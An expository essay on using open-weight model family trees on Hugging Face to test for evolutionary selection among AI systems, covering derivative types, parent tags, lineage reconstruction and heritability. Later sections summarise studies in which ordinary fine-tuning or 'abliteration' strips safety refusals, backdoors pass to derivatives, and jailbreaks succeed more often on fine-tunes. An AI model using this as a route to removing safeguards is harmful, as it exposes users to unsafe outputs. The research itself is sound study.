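# Open-weight model family trees as evidence about evolutionary selection among AI systems

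## Model hubs, derivative models and the conditions for selection

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download. People who download these models often alter them and publish the results, which others alter in turn. They publish mostly on model hubs, public websites that store, describe and rank models. The company Hugging Face runs the largest hub, whose *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late 2026.

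A derivative is a model made from another model, and its page on the hub often names the parent. Together, these pages form dated family trees. Biologists use similar records to study natural selection in animals and plants. Model family trees might likewise show whether selection occurs among AI systems, that is, whether some models leave more descendants because of a trait they have and whether that trait spreads as a result.

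Some writers argue that selection among AI systems will favour harmful traits, while critics reply that engineered systems do not evolve in the sense this argument requires. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites a continuing discussion of whether humans will keep directing the process. No published study appears to have used hub records to estimate selection on a behavioural trait, such as how often a model refuses requests.

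### Weights and the four kinds of derivative

A neural network's parameters, also called its weights, are the numbers it uses to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts them in many small steps so that the outputs fit the training data better. A language model with seven billion weights fills a file of about 15 gigabytes. The weights largely determine what the model can do and how it tends to behave, so anyone who copies the file also copies the model's abilities and habits.

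Descent among models means inheriting weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of who builds and downloads open models, counts a model as derived if its maker took another model's weights and then trained, quantized or merged them. Sharing a design or some code is not enough. By this definition, two models of different sizes from one developer can be unrelated. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), which analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, treats two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 as founders of separate families.

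Hugging Face distinguishes four kinds of derivative. A fine-tune results from further training of the parent's weights, usually on a smaller and more specialised body of data. In a slightly simplified version of the notation in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026),

θ_child = FT(θ_parent, D),

where θ is the full list of weights, D the new data and FT the training procedure. Any weight may change, but the changes tend to be small. A common measure of likeness is the cosine between two lists of weights, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they have nothing to do with each other. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, a report on a tool for tracing parentage, put the cosine between fine-tunes of the same base model at 0.99 or higher. A fine-tune may nonetheless write in another style, handle another language or refuse different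 requests.

An adapter leaves the parent's weights unchanged and adds a small correction to them when the two load together: W = W_base + ΔW. In the most common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), ΔW is the product of two narrow matrices. A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds almost 16.8 million numbers, while a LoRA correction to it may need only 65,536. The adapter file is therefore small, but it is useless without its base model. Its maker can also add the correction permanently and save the sum as a full set of weights, which can then be mistaken for an ordinary fine-tune. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) describes a seven-billion-parameter coding model whose trainers did this after each stage of training, so each new stage started from weights that included the earlier corrections.

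Merging needs no new training at all. The person making a merge combines the weights of two or more models, most often fine-tunes of one base. One widespread recipe takes the base B, works out how far each fine-tune W_i has moved from it, and adds a weighted sum of those movements:

W = B + Σ λ_i (W_i − B).

With two parents and both λ set to one half, B cancels out and the merge is the average of the parents. Because a merge has more than one parent, it turns a family tree into a network, much as sexual reproduction does.

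Quantization stores each weight with fewer binary digits so that the model runs on smaller machines. Sixteen digits can represent 65,536 values and four can represent only 16, so many weights have to be rounded, but the copy stays very close to the original. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a roughly four-bit copy of Mistral-7B, a 4.4-gigabyte file, with its full-precision parent and found a cosine similarity of 0.998, against 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. Quantization is a form of repackaging, which means uploading a model again in another format or precision without new training. A hub may list a quantized model as a child of the original, but in biological terms it resembles a slightly inexact clone.

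### The Granite family

Laufer and colleagues illustrate their data with the family of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. At the time of their snapshot, the family consisted of the base model and 146 derivatives, many of them from independent developers. The base model had eighteen children, of which five were fine-tunes and thirteen were quantizations. Only two of the fine-tunes and none of the quantizations had children of their own.

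The remaining two fine-tunes had descendants of their own. A developer modified the weights of one of them and uploaded the result, a grandchild of IBM's model whose weights had been changed twice, by different developers or at different times. Further uploads extended the tree to five generations. Besides the base model and its eighteen children, the tree contains 128 later descendants. All of them descend from those two fine-tunes, one of which has many more descendants than the other.

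Selection would produce such lopsidedness if the successful fine-tune had some trait that made people want to build on it, but so would luck or a well-known uploader. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations from a single family, so the size of the hub matters. Across the whole hub, Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tune, 40,922 chains of two such links and 10,965 chains of three. Roughly one recorded fine-tune in five therefore has a recorded grandparent. The longest lines run to nearly forty generations, but most are short, so a researcher following a trait over several generations has far fewer cases than one would expect from the total number of models.

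### What a hub records

Most of a hub's information about a model's identity comes from its model card, a text file that begins with a block of structured metadata. Hugging Face's documentation for uploaders, *Model Cards*, explains how to fill in this block. The hub itself adds dates and counts.

| Field | Contents | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Parent (base_model) | The base model, or a list of them for a merge | Uploader or uploading software |
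| Relation to parent | Fine-tune, adapter, merge or quantization | Hub, by inference; uploader can set it |
| Upload date (createdAt) | Day and time at which the model's page came into being | Hub |
| Licence | Terms of use | Uploader or uploading software |
| Task (pipeline_tag) | For example, text generation or image classification | Hub or software for many models; uploader can change it |
| Language | Languages that the model supports | Uploader or uploading software |
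| Downloads | Downloads over the last month, with a separate all-time count | Hub |
| Likes | Total likes since upload | Users of the hub |
| Trending score | Hugging Face's own number for ranking models | Hub |
| Children | Number of derivatives | Hub |

Researchers can fetch the records in bulk through Hugging Face's program library, whose fields include counts of children and all-time downloads (*Source code for huggingface_hub.hf_api*). The ordinary download figure also used to be cumulative, according to *Model Card Metadata Collection from Hugging Face to Foster*, but now covers only the last month, so figures from different years may not be comparable.

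Hugging Face upload dates are accurate only for models uploaded since 2 March 2022, when the site began to track upload times. It gave every older model that same date.

In the trending list of late 2026, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had 117,000 downloads, and another group's quantization of it had 1.38 million. The list also included an "abliterated" version, the uploaders' term for a model they have altered to suppress refusals, with 27,100. A researcher studying AI risk would be interested in the difference in refusals, but the standard metadata have no field for it, so they would have to rely on the name or download the models and test them.

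### Lewontin's three conditions

In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) named three conditions for natural selection. Individuals in a population must differ in form, physiology or behaviour. The different types must survive and reproduce at different rates. Parents and offspring must also correlate in how much they contribute to future generations (in his words, "fitness is heritable"). Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the idea.

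The conditions do not require genes. Lewontin pointed out that a population would evolve whether offspring resembled their parents because of chromosomes or culture. The conditions also do not require competition for scarce resources. If two strains of bacteria grow in unlimited broth and one divides faster, they undergo selection. A trait that raises fitness in one environment may have no effect in another. Lewontin described experiments by Sol Spiegelman's group in which RNA molecules multiplied in a test tube with the help of an enzyme. In the presence of a chemical that hindered copying, ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. If the two types started in equal numbers, after twenty minutes there would be about 35 resistant molecules for each ordinary one with the chemical, and still equal numbers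 without it.

Lewontin later changed the wording, and *Evolution and Natural Selection*, a chapter on the philosophy of biology, reproduces a version from 1985. This version requires offspring to resemble their parents in the varying traits, and different variants to leave different numbers of offspring. It suits hub data better because a researcher can examine one trait at a time. Suppose there are a hundred models, half with licence A and half with licence B, and each A model leaves three derivatives while each B model leaves one. If every derivative keeps its parent's licence, licence A's share rises from 50 per cent among the parents to 75 per cent among the offspring. If uploaders instead choose between the licences by tossing a coin, the share stays at about 50 per cent however many derivatives the A models leave.

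Of the conditions for selection, variation is the easiest to find on a hub. Laufer and colleagues counted 162 kinds of licence. Models also differ in task, language, size and behaviour, though only some of these differences appear in the metadata.

The parent tag is the essential record for studying inheritance, because it lets a researcher pair each derivative with its base model and compare the two. The analogy with organisms needs some adjusting, since a model inherits traits through two channels. Its weights, and with them much of its behaviour, come from the parent's file. Its licence and language tags come from whatever the uploader or the uploading software writes on the new card. Both channels count as inheritance under Lewontin's conditions, but a finding about tags may not hold for behaviour. The weights also carry forward whatever a model learned in fine-tuning. Biologists call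 the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, and Lo and Zhao show in a mathematical model that it can speed up adaptation considerably, because a population no longer has to wait for rare, well-adapted individuals to multiply.

The number of derivatives is the most direct record of reproduction, and upload dates show when each one appeared. Hubs offer no good measure of survival, because an old model can remain available as a parent long after people lose interest in it. Hugging Face (2026) reports that people engage with an open model for about six weeks on average.

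A person, or a program that a person set up, decides which model on a hub to copy and build on. This does not rule out selection, since Lewontin's conditions do not specify why some types reproduce more than others. Pigeon breeders choose which birds to mate, and the birds' traits change by selection. The conditions do require that variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction concern the same trait. For example, licences may vary between models, and some models may have thousands of derivatives, but this does not meet the conditions if the licence had no effect on the number of derivatives.

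### The hub as a natural experiment

To study selection experimentally, a biologist would assign organisms at random to different conditions and count their offspring. This is often impossible outside the laboratory, so biologists look for natural experiments, in which an event or circumstance exposes comparable groups to different conditions without the investigator's help. A well-known case is the 1977 drought on Daphne Major, a small island in the Galápagos. Small seeds ran short, and finches with deep beaks survived at higher rates because they could crack the large seeds that remained. Peter and Rosemary Grant had measured the birds beforehand, so they could compare the survivors with the dead, and then the survivors' offspring with the generation before the drought.

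A model hub offers some of the same advantages on a much larger scale. It holds thousands of lineages that began at different times from different base models, and anyone can inspect the records. According to a 2026 Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research, Alibaba's Qwen models had 151,448 derivatives, with roughly 180 to 210 more appearing each day. Those derivatives belong to many separate Qwen families, but few field biologists have dated records of so many births. A researcher can also still download a parent model from 2023 and test it beside its offspring.

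Uploaders pick a base model because it scores well, fits on their hardware, has a convenient licence or comes from a famous company. These properties tend to occur together, and the hub has nothing like random assignment to separate their effects. If models with permissive licences leave more derivatives, the licence may be the reason, or the companies that use such licences may make better models. The Grants had a similar difficulty, since deep-beaked finches also tend to be large, but they could point to a drought that changed the food supply for every bird on the island at once. A hub researcher has to find a comparable dated change that altered the prospects of certain models for reasons unrelated to their other traits.

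The family records are also incomplete. An earlier survey that Bin Adil and Aamir cite found that more than 60 per cent of models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. If an unrecorded fine-tune stands between a base model and its apparent child, two rounds of change can look like one. Methods for reconstructing trees may assume that no intermediate generation has gone unobserved, as *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* does. If models without a recorded parent differ from the rest, for instance because hobbyists fill in fewer fields than companies, the visible trees are a biased sample of the real ones.

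Finally, changes in the hub's labelling rules affect the records. Until August 2024, Hugging Face assumed that a model with a configuration file and no other sign of its library belonged to its own Transformers software library. For newer models, the uploader has to name the library. A count of library tags across that date could therefore show Transformers declining even if uploaders used it as much as before.

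## Identifying a model's parents

To study selection on a hub, a researcher has to know which models came from which. Models descend from one another by inheriting weights, so a natural definition is that model P is a parent of model C if C's maker produced C's weights from P's in a single operation, such as a round of training or a merge. This leaves open whether "one model" means a repository (a page on the hub with its files), a set of weights, or a whole family that a developer releases in several sizes. Botanists have a similar difficulty with quaking aspen, because thousands of trunks can grow from one root system, and either a trunk or the whole system could count as an individual.

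### Five hard cases

If someone downloads a model and uploads the same file under a new name, the hub holds two repositories but only one set of weights. A model fine-tuned from the copy is a grandchild of the original if researchers count repositories, but a child if they count weights. None of the four relations in Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* fits an exact copy.

Quantizing a model changes most of its stored numbers, so by the strictest standard the result is a new set of weights. But the maker has not trained anything, so a researcher may prefer to count the result as another copy. A similarity threshold cannot distinguish copies from new models, because fine-tunes of one base can be about as similar to each other as a quantized copy is to its parent. The rule has to depend on what the maker did to the weights, regardless of how much they changed.

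A merge of five models has five parents. If all five are direct fine-tunes of one base, the merge is in the second generation after the base. But parents often come from different generations. If they come from generations 1, 1, 2, 3 and 6, the merge is in generation 2 by the shortest line of descent and generation 7 by the longest. Adding one to the parents' average generation gives 3.6.

Some developers train a new model from random starting weights on text that another model wrote, which is a form of distillation. The new model may pick up the other model's style and habits, but it inherits no weights, so it is a founder under the definition above. The hub has no label for this relation either. Distilled models that start from an existing model's weights do have a parent. For example, developers made the DeepSeek-distilled Qwen models by training Qwen models on DeepSeek's outputs, so Qwen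 is the parent.

Two sizes of one release usually have no parent tag linking them, which is correct if the developer trained each size separately. A researcher who treats the family as the individual would see the two sizes as parts of one individual, and the next release may be its offspring. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Qwen2 and Qwen3, which clearly continue one line of work but have no link in Hugging Face's family records. Hugging Face has a separate field, new_version, where the maker of an older model can name its successor. This field records succession in a product line, whether or not the newer model inherited any weights.

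The table shows the generation number of each model if the original model is generation 0.

| Case | Counting repositories | Counting sets of weights | Counting families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified re-upload | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Quantization | 1 | 1, or 0 if rounding does not make a new individual | 0 |
| Merge of five fine-tunes of the original | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Model trained from scratch on the original's outputs | 0 (founder) | 0 (founder) | 0 (founder of another family) |
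| Another size of the same release | 0 (founder) | 0 (founder) | 0 (same individual) |

For a study of behaviour, the most useful individual is a set of weights produced by training or merging, because behaviour changes mainly at those steps. Quantizations and re-uploads of those weights then count as copies. For a study of licences or language tags, it is better to treat each repository as an individual, since even an exact copy can carry a new licence. A line that runs from a base model through a re-upload and a quantization to a fine-tune contains three generations of repositories but only one round of training after the base model. A researcher who counted repositories would therefore report a third as much behavioural change per generation as one who counted rounds of training.

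### How complete the parent tags are

In an undated count on Librarian Bots' *Base model explorer*, a tool for browsing family relations on Hugging Face, 336,632 of 886,925 models (38 per cent) had a declared parent. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) reports a parent tag on 568,496 of the 1,922,385 models on the hub as of 8 August 2025 (29.6 per cent). Wei and colleagues found a usable parent link for 750,495 of 2,556,240 models (29.4 per cent) on 3 February 2026. They also searched adapter settings and other metadata when the tag was missing, so the share with a parent tag may have been slightly lower.

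These percentages do not measure how many derivatives declare their parents. A model without a tag may be an undeclared derivative, a true founder or an empty page. *HuggingGraph* (Rahman, Gao and Ji, 2025) found that nearly 400,000 of the 1.8 million models on the hub in June 2025 were empty and that about 550,000 more had no metadata beyond a name. Without 400,000 empty pages, the August 2025 share would be about 37 per cent. Automated mass uploads can also move the share in either direction. *HuggingGraph* also reports that only 2.79 per cent of models have a "model tree". That figure probably measures something narrower than a declared parent, because the paper's network contains 305,636 derivatives, about six times as many models as 2.79 per cent represents.

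Declared parents can also be wrong, since uploaders report them and the hub has no procedure for checking them. Errors can arise because fine-tunes, merges and quantizations all use the same field to list their parents, as a reply in the Hugging Face discussion *Add base_model* explains. For example, if a merge's card lists five parents and someone who quantizes the merge copies the card without changing that field, the quantization appears to descend directly from those five models, and the merge is missing from its recorded ancestry.

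The type of relation can also be misleading. Wei and colleagues' sample tree shows Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B as a merge of an image encoder from Google and a language model from Alibaba. The two networks have different shapes, so nobody could have averaged their weights. The tree probably labels the model a merge because its card lists more than one parent.

Some missing parents appear in the text of the model card. Rahman and colleagues used software to find phrases such as "fine-tuned from Llama-2" and turned them into links. This works only if the uploader named the parent precisely enough to identify one model.

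### Recovering parents without tags

When the model card does not help, a researcher can compare the models themselves. The methods for doing this need different kinds of access and produce different kinds of tree. An unrooted tree shows which models are closely related but has no starting point. A rooted tree has a starting point, and a directed tree also shows which model in each connected pair is the parent.

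| Method | Access needed | Result | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhyloLM | Short outputs | Unrooted tree, every model at a tip | Similar outputs reflect descent; no model in the sample is another's ancestor |
| LLM DNA | Full answers | Similarity scores and a tree with an estimated root | Similar outputs reflect descent; all lines change at similar rates |
| Provenance testing | Next-token predictions | A yes or no for one pair, without direction | The tester has control models known to be unrelated |
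| Fine-tuning path inference | Probabilities for chosen texts | Directed tree | Known founder and tasks; no missing intermediate models; no merges |
| MoTHer | Weights | Directed tree | One parent per model; the parent is in the sample |

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, adapted a method from population genetics. Geneticists compare populations by how often each variant of a gene, or allele, occurs in them. In PhyloLM a language model takes the place of a population, a short opening text takes the place of a gene, and the next token (a word or part of a word) takes the place of an allele. The researcher has each model continue 128 texts, 32 times each, and records how often each token comes up. The similarity of two models is

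S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √(Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)²),

where P₁(a|g) is the share of model 1's continuations of text g that begin with token a, and the sums run over all texts and tokens. Suppose there is only one text, which one model continues with "cat" three times in four and "dog" otherwise, while another model produces each word half the time. S is then 0.89, and the genetic distance, −log S, is 0.11.

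The neighbour-joining algorithm turns the distances into a tree. It starts with every model attached to a central point, joins the two that are closest to each other relative to their distances from the rest, and repeats this, treating the joined pair as one unit. The branching points represent ancestors, which in biology are usually extinct. On a hub the ancestors are still present, and the algorithm puts a base model such as Mistral 7B at a tip beside its fine-tunes instead of at a branching point.

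Yax and colleagues tested the method on five Mistral derivatives with a known history, none of them an ancestor of another, and recovered the branching correctly. When they used computer code as the opening texts, the branching was right but the root was in the wrong place, so they drew their other trees without roots. Across 111 open and 45 closed models, most families formed clear clusters. OPT, Pythia and Falcon models were more mixed. Their developers had trained models on versions of the same collection of web pages, so models that share only training data can appear to share an ancestor.

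Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, compared whole answers. They gave 600 prompts to each of 305 models and used a separate model to convert every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then combined each model's lists and compressed them into a short vector, the model's "DNA". They trained a classifier on four fifths of a set of 83 related pairs, taken from the hub's family records, and 83 random pairs, and tested it on the rest. The best version had a 99.2% chance of ranking a related pair above an unrelated one, compared with 78.8% for PhyloLM.

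Half the pairs in this test were related, which makes it much easier than searching a hub. The precision and recall of the best version imply that it linked about one unrelated pair in ten. The 305 models form 46,360 pairs, with only 83 documented relationships, so at the same rate it would produce more than 4,000 false links. Some of these apparent errors would be real relationships that nobody recorded. The cards of Vicuna-7B-v1.1 and Orca-2-13B describe them as fine-tunes of Llama but omit the version. Vicuna's DNA vector is among those of the Llama base models, and Orca's is among those of the chat versions. The DeepSeek-distilled Qwen models were also near other Qwen models, which suggests that their parent's weights affected the vectors more than their teacher's outputs did.

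Wu and colleagues also built a tree by neighbour joining and put its root halfway between the two most distant tips. This is reasonable if all lineages change at about the same rate, but their tree suggests that Qwen and Gemma changed faster than Llama. Distance also does not grow in proportion to the amount of training. Fine-tuning Llama3-8B-Instruct on ten examples moved its vector by 0.69, while 10,000 examples moved it by only 0.80.

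Output-based methods infer descent from similar behaviour, so the parents and offspring they identify will behave alike almost by construction. Researchers studying selection therefore need another way to identify parents, such as tags or weights, if they want to test whether offspring inherit their parents' behaviour.

Model provenance testing, which Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena published in 2025, also relies on outputs but tests one pair of models at a time. According to *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, it measures how similar two models' next-token predictions are and compares the result with the similarity among control models that have no common descent. Unusually high similarity indicates a relationship, but the measure is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which model is the parent. The same paper extended the test to whole trees by linking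 the models whose predictions differed least. On 25 small trees that the researchers had made themselves, this method identified 62 per cent of parents with texts from the models' training data and 51 per cent with similar texts that the models had not seen. The researchers had to supply the founder to give the links a direction.

Their own method gets the direction from the effect of fine-tuning on probabilities. Training on a task raises the probability that a model assigns to the training examples, and a child inherits its parent's gains. For each task τ the researcher calculates

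δ_τ(f → m) = average of (S_m − S_f),

where f is a candidate parent, m is the model in question, and S is the average log-probability per token that a model assigns to the correct answer. If f is the true parent, only the task of m's own fine-tuning should show a gain. The score for f is therefore

s(f → m) = δ_(1) − max(δ_(2), |δ_min|),

that is, the largest gain minus either the second-largest gain or the size of the lowest value, whichever is greater.

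Suppose someone fine-tunes a base model for mathematics, which raises δ for that task by 0.6, and someone else fine-tunes the result for translation, which raises δ for translation by 0.8. The mathematics model scores 0.8 as a candidate parent of the translation model, because only translation has improved since. The base model scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, because both tasks have improved. The translation model scores −0.8 as a candidate parent of the mathematics model. An algorithm then chooses the directed tree with the highest total score.

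This method found the right parent for 74 per cent of models when the researchers used actual training examples, and for 56 per cent when they used similar unseen texts. Naming the founder as every model's parent would have been right for 32 per cent. The researchers gave the method the founder and a complete list of tasks, and they made every fine-tune on a single task with the same training settings, which uploaders on a hub don't have to do. When the method wasn't given the founder, it identified the founder from unseen texts in only 15 of 25 trees.

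Researchers can also compare the weights of open-weight models directly. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) describes a method called MoTHer, which first sorts models into families by the distance between their weights. Within a family, it scores each possible parent-child link by combining distance with kurtosis, a measure of how much extreme values contribute to the spread of the weights, to estimate which model came first. An algorithm then looks for the directed tree with the lowest total score. If it first makes two models each other's parent, it treats them as one model and chooses again, repeating until no loops remain.

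Weight distance is strong evidence of a family relationship. In the 25 small trees of the fine-tuning path study, linking models by weight distance alone recovered every parent–child pair, but not which model in each pair was the parent. Upload dates could help with this on a real hub, since people usually upload a child after its parent. Missing models are a harder problem, because the algorithm has to connect every model to another in the sample. If a child's true parent is private or deleted, the algorithm will attach the child to a grandparent, a sibling or some other relative.

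### Merges turn the tree into a network

A merge has several lines of descent, which may lead back to different founders. A tree of n models has n − 1 links, so the number of extra links measures how far the hub departs from a tree. The largest connected group in Wei and colleagues' data has 299,490 models and 324,020 links, which is 24,531 more links than a tree of that size would have. The group includes BERT, GPT-2 and Qwen1.5-7B, which different companies trained independently. Without merges, these would head three separate families. Models with several declared parents have joined them into one group that holds 44 per cent of the network, although only about 2 per cent of the models are merges.

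Such links distort counts of offspring. If five fine-tunes are merged and each is credited with a child, the total is five offspring for one new model. A researcher can correct the total by giving each parent a fifth of the credit, but the parents may not have contributed equally, and the parent field does not record their proportions. The same uncertainty affects comparisons between a merge and its parents. Biologists often compare offspring with the average of mother and father, who each contribute about half the genes, whereas a merge may be 90 per cent one parent.

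Statistics that correct for shared ancestry have a related problem. Biologists who compare species often assume that two species resemble each other in proportion to the history they shared before their lines separated. A merge of a coding model and a mathematics model shares some history with each parent that the parents do not share with each other. A tree-building algorithm has to place the merge on one parent's branch or somewhere between the two, and every position misstates at least one relationship.

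Wei and colleagues' own index of whether a new model displaces its parent as a starting point for later work is an example of how merges enter a formula. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the index is

(X − Z) / (X + Y + Z),

where X counts later models that derive from the new model only, Z those that derive from its parent only, and Y those that derive from both. If derivation means a direct link, Y is always zero in a tree. In their worked example, X is 3, Y is 1 and Z is 2, which gives 0.17, and without the model that derives from both the index would be 0.20.

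Laufer and colleagues left merges out of their analysis of fine-tuning so that they could work with trees. This simplifies the statistics, but a fine-tune of a merge then appears to belong to a new family founded by the merge. Methods that reconstruct descent as a graph also become unreliable when there are merges, according to *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026). *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) proposes a shared map of models whose links represent the operations that turned one set of weights into another. With such a map, a researcher could run a tree-based analysis on the families without merges, repeat it on the full network with credit divided among each merge's parents, and see whether the result depends on how merges are counted.

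## Heritability: whether offspring resemble their parents

Selection can change a population only if offspring resemble their parents in the trait concerned. Biologists measure this resemblance as heritability, which they can estimate from the slope of a line relating offspring to parents:

slope = Cov(P, O) / Var(P),

where P is the parent's value for the trait and O the offspring's. The covariance, Cov, measures how far the two rise and fall together, and the variance, Var, measures how much parents differ from one another. With a slope of 1, a ten-point difference between two parents becomes, on average, a ten-point difference between their offspring. With a slope of 0 it disappears. If the parents that leave the most offspring differ from the average parent, the slope determines how much of that difference reaches the next generation.

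Suppose three base models refuse 90, 70 and 50 per cent of harmful requests, and one fine-tune of each refuses 60, 40 and 20 per cent. Each fine-tune differs from the fine-tunes' average of 40 by the same amount as its parent differs from the parents' average of 70 (+20, 0 and −20 points). The covariance between parents and offspring therefore equals the variance among parents, and the slope is 1, although every fine-tune refuses 30 points less than its parent. This shared drop is a transmission bias, a consistent difference between offspring and parents, and it does not affect the slope. If the fine-tunes had refused 50, 40 and 30 per cent, the average drop would still be 30 points, but the slope would be 0.5.

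For a yes-or-no trait, such as whether a model has a certain licence, the slope is the share of offspring with the trait when the parent has it, minus the share when the parent does not. Parents and children can match often even when the slope is 0. If 90 per cent of derivatives carried the Apache 2.0 licence whatever their parents carried, 90 per cent of the children of Apache models would match their parents. Laufer and colleagues found a change of licence on 15 per cent of 320,065 parent–child links and a change of task on 23 per cent. Most children keep both traits, but these rates alone are not enough to calculate the slope.

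For merges, P is the parents' average, weighted by each parent's contribution. If a merge takes equal parts of k unrelated parents and its trait is exactly their average, the slope on the average is 1, but the slope on any single parent is 1/k. Parents of a merge often share a base model and resemble each other, in which case the single-parent slope is between 1/k and 1.

Measurement error in the parents' scores pulls the estimated slope towards zero. Testing each parent on only a few prompts adds random noise to P, which raises its variance but not its covariance with the offspring's scores. If the true variance among parents is 100 and the noise adds 25, a true slope of 1 will appear as 0.8. Noise in the offspring's scores makes the estimate less precise but does not pull it towards zero.

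### Family resemblance in metadata

In the largest study of resemblance on a hub, Laufer and colleagues treated the text of each model's metadata as its DNA. Their main measure, TF-IDF, counts the terms in a model's metadata and gives more weight to those that are rare across the hub. The similarity of two models is the cosine between their lists of weighted counts. They also tried plain counts and an edit distance, the smallest number of character changes that turns one text into the other. They applied all three measures to the model cards too, which about two thirds of the models had.

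They restricted the comparison to links between parents and fine-tunes. This still left too many pairs to compare them all, because a parent with 500 children contributes 124,750 sibling pairs. They therefore drew random samples in which each parent's chance of selection was proportional to the number of pairs it contributed, and sampled larger groups, such as a parent, its child and its grandchild, in the same way. They used pairs drawn from the whole hub as a baseline.

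Models in the same family were much more alike than random pairs. Similarity fell with both the number of generations and the number of links between two models, so a parent and child were more alike than an uncle and nephew. But siblings were more alike than parent and child. If fine-tuning changed traits at random, siblings would be less alike than parent and child, because each sibling would have departed from the parent in its own way. Laufer and colleagues concluded that mutation on the hub is fast and directed, meaning that fine-tunes of the same parent tend to change in the same ways. Their separate counts of changes in licences, languages and documentation also point to directional change.

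Tags that name the parent model may explain part of the sibling result. One Romanian-language fine-tune on Hugging Face has two such tags, one beginning "base_model:" and the other "base_model:finetune:". Every fine-tune of the same parent should have these two tags, but the parent does not. The paper lists such tags as part of the metadata and describes no step that removes them. The parent's metadata include its own name, so they share some words with these tags, but siblings share the complete tags. TF-IDF also gives extra weight to rare terms, and a particular parent's name is usually rare.

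For example, suppose a parent has ten equally weighted terms in its metadata, and each child replaces two of them at random with terms that no other model uses. The similarity between parent and child is 0.80, and the similarity between siblings averages 0.64. If every child also has a term that names the parent, with twice the weight of the others, the average similarity between siblings rises to 0.74 and the similarity between parent and child falls to 0.68, even though the children's other terms mutate as randomly as before.

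Laufer and colleagues found similar patterns in model cards, but cards have much the same problem. The metadata at the top of a derivative's card usually includes the parent's name, and about 30 per cent of derivatives have cards that contain the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". When a program writes the cards, siblings can resemble each other without inheriting anything.

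The largest families also dominate the sibling average. The links between parents and fine-tunes produce 119.8 million sibling pairs, or about 1,250 siblings for the average fine-tune. A few huge families, perhaps filled by automated uploads, could produce the result even if it did not hold in most others. To check, a researcher could recalculate the similarities without the tags that name parents, giving every family equal weight. They should also leave out upload dates, because Hugging Face gave all its oldest models the same date.

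Even if siblings remained closer to each other than to their parent after these corrections, heritability could still be high. In the refusal example, two fine-tunes of the first parent might both refuse 60 per cent of harmful requests. Their refusal rates would be identical and 30 points from their parent's, but the slope of offspring on parents would still be 1.

*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* reports that child models keep 98.2 per cent of the settings named in their parent's configuration file and 88.4 per cent of the parent's tags. These figures also need to be compared with those for unrelated models. Many settings describe the network's design, which fine-tuning normally leaves unchanged, and unrelated models of the same design would share them.

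### Weights and behaviour

Metadata, weights and behaviour can differ greatly in heritability. Offspring inherit weights almost intact. *Inherited Weights* (2026) lists what comes with them: most of the model's knowledge, its tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), its cultural assumptions, and hidden features such as memorised training text and backdoors. Fine-tuning seldom replaces any of these completely, but refusals are much easier to change.

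In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 on 100 ordinary instructions and answers, with no harmful content. The models gave unsafe answers to between 0 and 7 per cent of harmful requests before fine-tuning, and to between 60 and 86 per cent afterwards. General abilities declined much less. Llama's score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 69 to 55 per cent, and Qwen's from 74 to 70.

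The fine-tuned models kept much of the mechanism that produces refusals. Copying the final layer's activity from a safe model into its fine-tuned child restored 97 per cent of the difference in the two models' tendency to refuse. Training on ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to 0 per cent. A child can lose a behaviour but keep most of what produces it, and a grandchild can then regain the behaviour after very little training. A slope calculated over one generation would not measure this retained mechanism.

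*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes something similar over ten generations. The experimenters tracked a trait as it passed down three lineages by subliminal transfer, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher's outputs that have no obvious connection with it. The trait appeared in 56 per cent of answers in the first generation and 21 per cent in the tenth, but in none of 300 answers from the base model. The average loss was about a tenth of the remaining expression per generation, though most of the decline came early. The trait's signal in a probe of the models' internal activity weakened at most about half as much as the behaviour, depending on the layer, so offspring carried more of the trait than their answers showed.

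Fine-tuning does not always change refusals this much. In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA adapters for Llama 3.1 on six datasets and tested the resulting models with three automated jailbreaking methods. The attacks succeeded 18.8 per cent of the time against the parent, 20.0 to 21.7 per cent against the models trained on general instructions, engineering, law or cybersecurity, and 42.5 and 61.7 per cent against the two trained on harmful datasets. All six models' MMLU scores stayed within 1.5 points of the parent's. Because the six share one parent, the parent-offspring slope is undefined, but the experiment shows that siblings can differ widely in their resistance to attacks while hardly differing in MMLU scores.

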